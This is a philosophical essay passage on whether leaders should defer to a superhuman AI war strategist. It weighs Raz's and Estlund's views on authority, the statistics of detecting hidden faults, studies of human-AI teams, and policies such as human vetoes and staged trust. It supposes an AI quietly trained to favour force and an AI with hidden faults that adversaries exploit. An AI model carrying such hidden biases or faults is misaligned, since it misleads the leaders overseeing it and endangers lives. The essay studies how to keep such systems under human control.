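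Raz's claim also has limits, because a directive replaces only the reasons within the authority's scope. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a manager's instructions override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but may not override the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. A commander who defers to the AI on a column's route could still refuse to send it through a refugee camp.

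### "What makes you boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise alone does not give anyone authority over others. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he called the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, he argued, that would not entitle them to rule everyone else. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, but he thinks their knowledge can justify their power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept their claim to it.

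An AI strategist would struggle to pass this test. Estlund worried that highly educated voters might share some unmeasured trait that distorts their moral judgement. Citizens could suspect something similar of an AI, for instance that a company with military contracts had trained it to favour force. On Estlund's view, the AI would fail the test if this suspicion were reasonable, even if it were false.

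Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's test came close to a circular defence of democracy. His reply is strongest when it is easy to establish who knows best and the majority's mistakes kill people. Supporters of an AI strategist would say their case meets both conditions.

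A leader who follows an AI remains the boss in law, just as a patient who takes a doctor's advice still decides. But unlike patients, leaders risk other people's lives, under a mandate those people gave them. If a prime minister signs whatever the AI recommends, citizens are subject to a judgement they did not choose. Estlund's objection therefore depends on whether the leader's mandate allows them to rely on the AI in this way.

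### Means and ends

Expertise counts most when everyone agrees on the goal. If the cabinet has decided to hold a province and to keep neutral countries out of the war, the best way to do both is largely a matter of fact, and the AI may know more. But ministers who accept all of the AI's forecasts can still reasonably disagree about whether the province is worth the deaths, because that depends on what they value.

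Many military choices involve both means and ends. Starving a garrison out and storming it may both succeed, but they kill different people, so choosing between them is partly a judgment about whose deaths matter more, even if the staff presents it as a technical question. The choice of aims also depends on the means, since leaders should, as Clausewitz held, give up an aim when the sacrifices it requires outweigh its value. Ministers therefore need the AI's forecasts to choose their aims, but they don't need its recommendation.

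A people may also value making its own decisions about war, regardless of how well it decides. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that good outcomes alone cannot explain why democratic decisions have authority. The philosopher Anna Stilz holds that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities, because otherwise large parts of their lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. Her account explains why it would be wrong for one state to annex another even if the annexing state then governed the population justly.

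*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that, on Raz's account, authority is legitimate only where acting correctly matters more than deciding for yourself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have someone better at matchmaking choose for them. Deciding to go to war may be similar for a nation, since its citizens will have to live with having chosen it.

However, the argument from self-government applies only to risks that a people imposes on itself. Foreign civilians gain nothing from the attacking country's freedom to make its own mistakes. If a trustworthy AI warns that an invasion will kill 100,000 of them and achieve nothing, the government can't justify invading by its right to decide for itself. An AI's advice against starting a war therefore deserves more deference than its advice to start one.

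### Could voters authorise deference?

Estlund wrote in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that his question is not rhetorical and sometimes has a satisfactory answer. The most natural answer here is that voters gave their permission. A legislature could pass a law letting the government follow a named AI on specified kinds of decision, such as moving reserves, until a fixed date. The AI's influence would then rest on a public vote, and its expertise would only be the voters' reason for granting it.

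To give real consent, voters would have to know what they were agreeing to. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to object, and objecting is easy and would not do them serious harm. A secret AI programme does not meet these conditions, because citizens cannot object to something they have not heard of. Telling them after a war has started would be little better, since by then rejecting the AI might mean changing the plan in the middle of a battle.

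Consent also has limits. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that people could not authorise a government to destroy or enslave them. By that reasoning, a general vote for AI direction would not cover a plan that sacrificed a whole region. Raz gave consent only a small role because he thought agreeing to obey a bad authority does not normally make it a good one. Voters' permission would answer Estlund's objection, but it would not show that the AI is worth following.

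### What "proved" requires

Calling a strategist "proved better" assumes that people agree on what success means, and Renic doubts they can in war. Even with an agreed measure, leaders would need to know that the AI is better. Kirby quotes Raz as writing that "to exist authorities must be knowable", and that something is knowable if an inquiry suited to its importance would establish it. But Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest an AI might have authority over a leader who could not tell that it deserved it, which would not help a leader decide whether to defer.

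Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's whole account because of this condition. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a related problem for superintelligent systems. On Raz's account, people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning if they can assess its track record, but a very large gap in ability might prevent even that. This problem is easy to exaggerate, because someone who knows no meteorology can still check whether a forecast of rain was right. But wars provide far fewer results to check than weather forecasts do.

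The break-even point shows how long a track record a leader would need. If a success is worth 1, following the AI gains 0.2 per decision on average, because it raises the chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent. Suppose the AI also has a hidden fault that, in each decision, has probability *p* of causing a disaster with a loss of L. The average loss per decision is *p* × L, so the fault outweighs the gain when *p* exceeds 0.2/L. The table values a success at 5,000 lives, as in the example of the ten campaigns.

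| Cost of the disaster (L) | In lives | Break-even probability | Fault-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

The last column shows how many trials without a disaster are needed before an AI with exactly the break-even fault rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record. With a 1 per cent fault rate, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at about 300 trials. If one disaster occurs during the trials, the requirement rises to about 470 trials for L = 20 and 23,700 for L = 1,000.

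A government in an emergency might accept a standard lower than 95 per cent. A common rule estimates the fault rate after *n* trials without a fault as 1 in *n* + 2. A leader who acted on that estimate would need only about 100 such trials for L = 20 and 5,000 for L = 1,000. Human staffs also cause disasters, so the comparison depends on the difference between the two disaster rates. If the staff's plans lead to the same disaster 0.5 per cent of the time, the AI's plans could do so up to 1.5 per cent of the time before the staff became the better choice.

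Wars are too rare to supply these trials, so militaries would have to simulate them, and a simulator that left out whatever triggers the fault would not reveal it even in 15,000 trials. Umpired wargames are more realistic, but running 15,000 of them at one a day would take 41 years. The trials must also differ from one another in ways that matter, because 300 versions of the same invasion count as fewer than 300 independent tests. If an enemy searched for the fault, as KataGo's attackers did, the AI could also fail far more often than it did in the trials.

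Deferring to an AI is easier to justify in medicine. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) accepts that patients can rely on an opaque system whose accuracy doctors have measured in randomised trials. It points out that this reasoning does not apply to a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts rearrest, since nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. A leader who attacks first on an AI's advice would likewise never learn whether the enemy would have attacked.

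### Does it help if people can overrule the AI?

One response to hidden faults is to give a person the final say. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

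Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. When people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, it scored 0.54 worse than the AI alone. A superhuman strategist would by definition fall into the second case.

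In one experiment, people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When the same experiment used pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and people with its advice 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a staff that plans worse than the AI will often overrule it when its plan is the better one.

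Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reported on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers, so some errors may remain.

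Doctors also gained little from access to a much better adviser in a 2024 experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Those using the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent.

These experiments have two weaknesses as a guide to war. They compare the human-AI combination with whichever side scored better in the same experiment, and because the better score is partly luck, the comparison is slightly biased against the combination. More importantly, they measure average performance on tasks with known answers, while a human veto in war is mainly meant to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who lowers average performance could still be worth keeping if they prevent such disasters.

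Suppose review lowers the AI's success rate from 80 to 75 per cent but prevents half of the disasters. That drop is a quarter of the AI's lead over the staff, and people gave up a little over a fifth of the AI's lead in the hotel experiment. Review then lowers the expected result by 0.05 and avoids an expected loss of half of *p* × L, so it is worth keeping if *p* is above 0.1/L. With L at 20, a leader could start using the AI's plans with human review after about 200 fault-free trials, but would need about 600 before dropping the review. With L at 1,000, the figures are about 10,000 and 30,000. Review would be much harder to justify if reviewers caught only one disaster in ten, and nobody has measured how many they would catch.

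### Four policies compared

A leader could follow the AI on everything, follow it only on how to achieve goals the leader sets, keep a veto but use it only for reasons defined in advance, or extend trust in stages as evidence builds up.

| Policy | Estlund's objection | A people's right to decide its wars | Hidden faults | Harmful overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deference | Met only if voters authorise it | Not met | Not met | Met |
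| Deference on means only | Largely met, since elected leaders set the aims | Met, unless the means decide the ends | Not met | Met |
| Veto on stated grounds | Partly met | Met only if leaving the aims is a ground for veto | Partly met | Largely met |
| Staged trust | Met if a legislature approves each stage | Met if the stages stop short of deciding on war | Met only where trials are realistic | Met only in the later stages |

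Full deference makes the best use of the AI's average performance, but it would be reasonable only if the aims were settled, the fault rate was known to be tiny and voters had agreed to it. The opening minutes of a missile attack, when the delay from a human check would do the most harm, might come close to meeting these conditions. Pressure from rivals might push leaders to defer fully in other situations, but it would not make hidden faults in the AI less likely.

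Deferring to the AI only on means is easier to defend and fits the evidence on teams a little better. In the 2026 analysis, teams of people and AI did better when they divided the work than when they did not. That finding is exploratory, and other features of those experiments may explain the difference. To keep ministers in control of ends, the AI would have to refer back to them any choice that its instructions did not settle, such as whether to storm the garrison or starve it.

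Lange's grounds for withholding deference can serve as a model for the veto. A government might allow a commander to stop an AI's plan in these cases:

- The situation is outside the conditions in which anyone tested the AI, such as its first winter campaign.
- The AI has shown a repeated error, such as overestimating fuel stocks in its last three operations.
- Another adviser with a comparable record disagrees. A staff that plans less well than the AI would not count on its own.
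- The commander has evidence that the AI probably did not consider, such as a private peace offer.
- The plan breaks a limit that the government has set. (This one is not on Lange's list.)

A ground for vetoing the AI's plan is useful if the AI does worse than the staff in the cases it covers. Suppose the staff's plans succeed 60 per cent of the time when the AI's maps are out of date. If out-of-date maps cut the AI's success rate from 80 to 40 per cent, a veto on that ground raises the chance of success by 20 points. If they cut it only to 70, a veto lowers the chance by 10 points. Exercises could measure this for each ground, and the government could drop the ones that do harm. The listed grounds can't catch a fault that gives no sign, and a commander who dislikes a plan can usually find some evidence that the AI "did not consider". Someone other than the commander should therefore check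 afterwards whether the stated ground was real.

With staged trust, a military would start with decisions that it makes often and can reverse. An army that sends out ten convoys a day completes 300 in a month, so it could test an AI's routes in real operations instead of in a simulator. The military would then extend the AI's role to reserves and later to whole campaigns. It would require a new track record at each stage, because skill at routing convoys is weak evidence of skill at judging an enemy's will to fight. It would also have to start a new record when the vendor replaced the model. Vendors and commanders would want to shorten this process, and an enemy who had found a fault in the AI might wait to use it until the AI was in charge of something important.

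The policies work better together than separately. Ministers could set the aims, the AI could plan within them, commanders could veto on stated grounds, and a legislature could decide when to move to the next stage. This arrangement doesn't resolve decisions like a nuclear strike, for which 15,000 realistic trials can't be run. A leader would have to keep judging each of those plans independently, and accept that a staff with the worse record might sometimes choose the worse plan.
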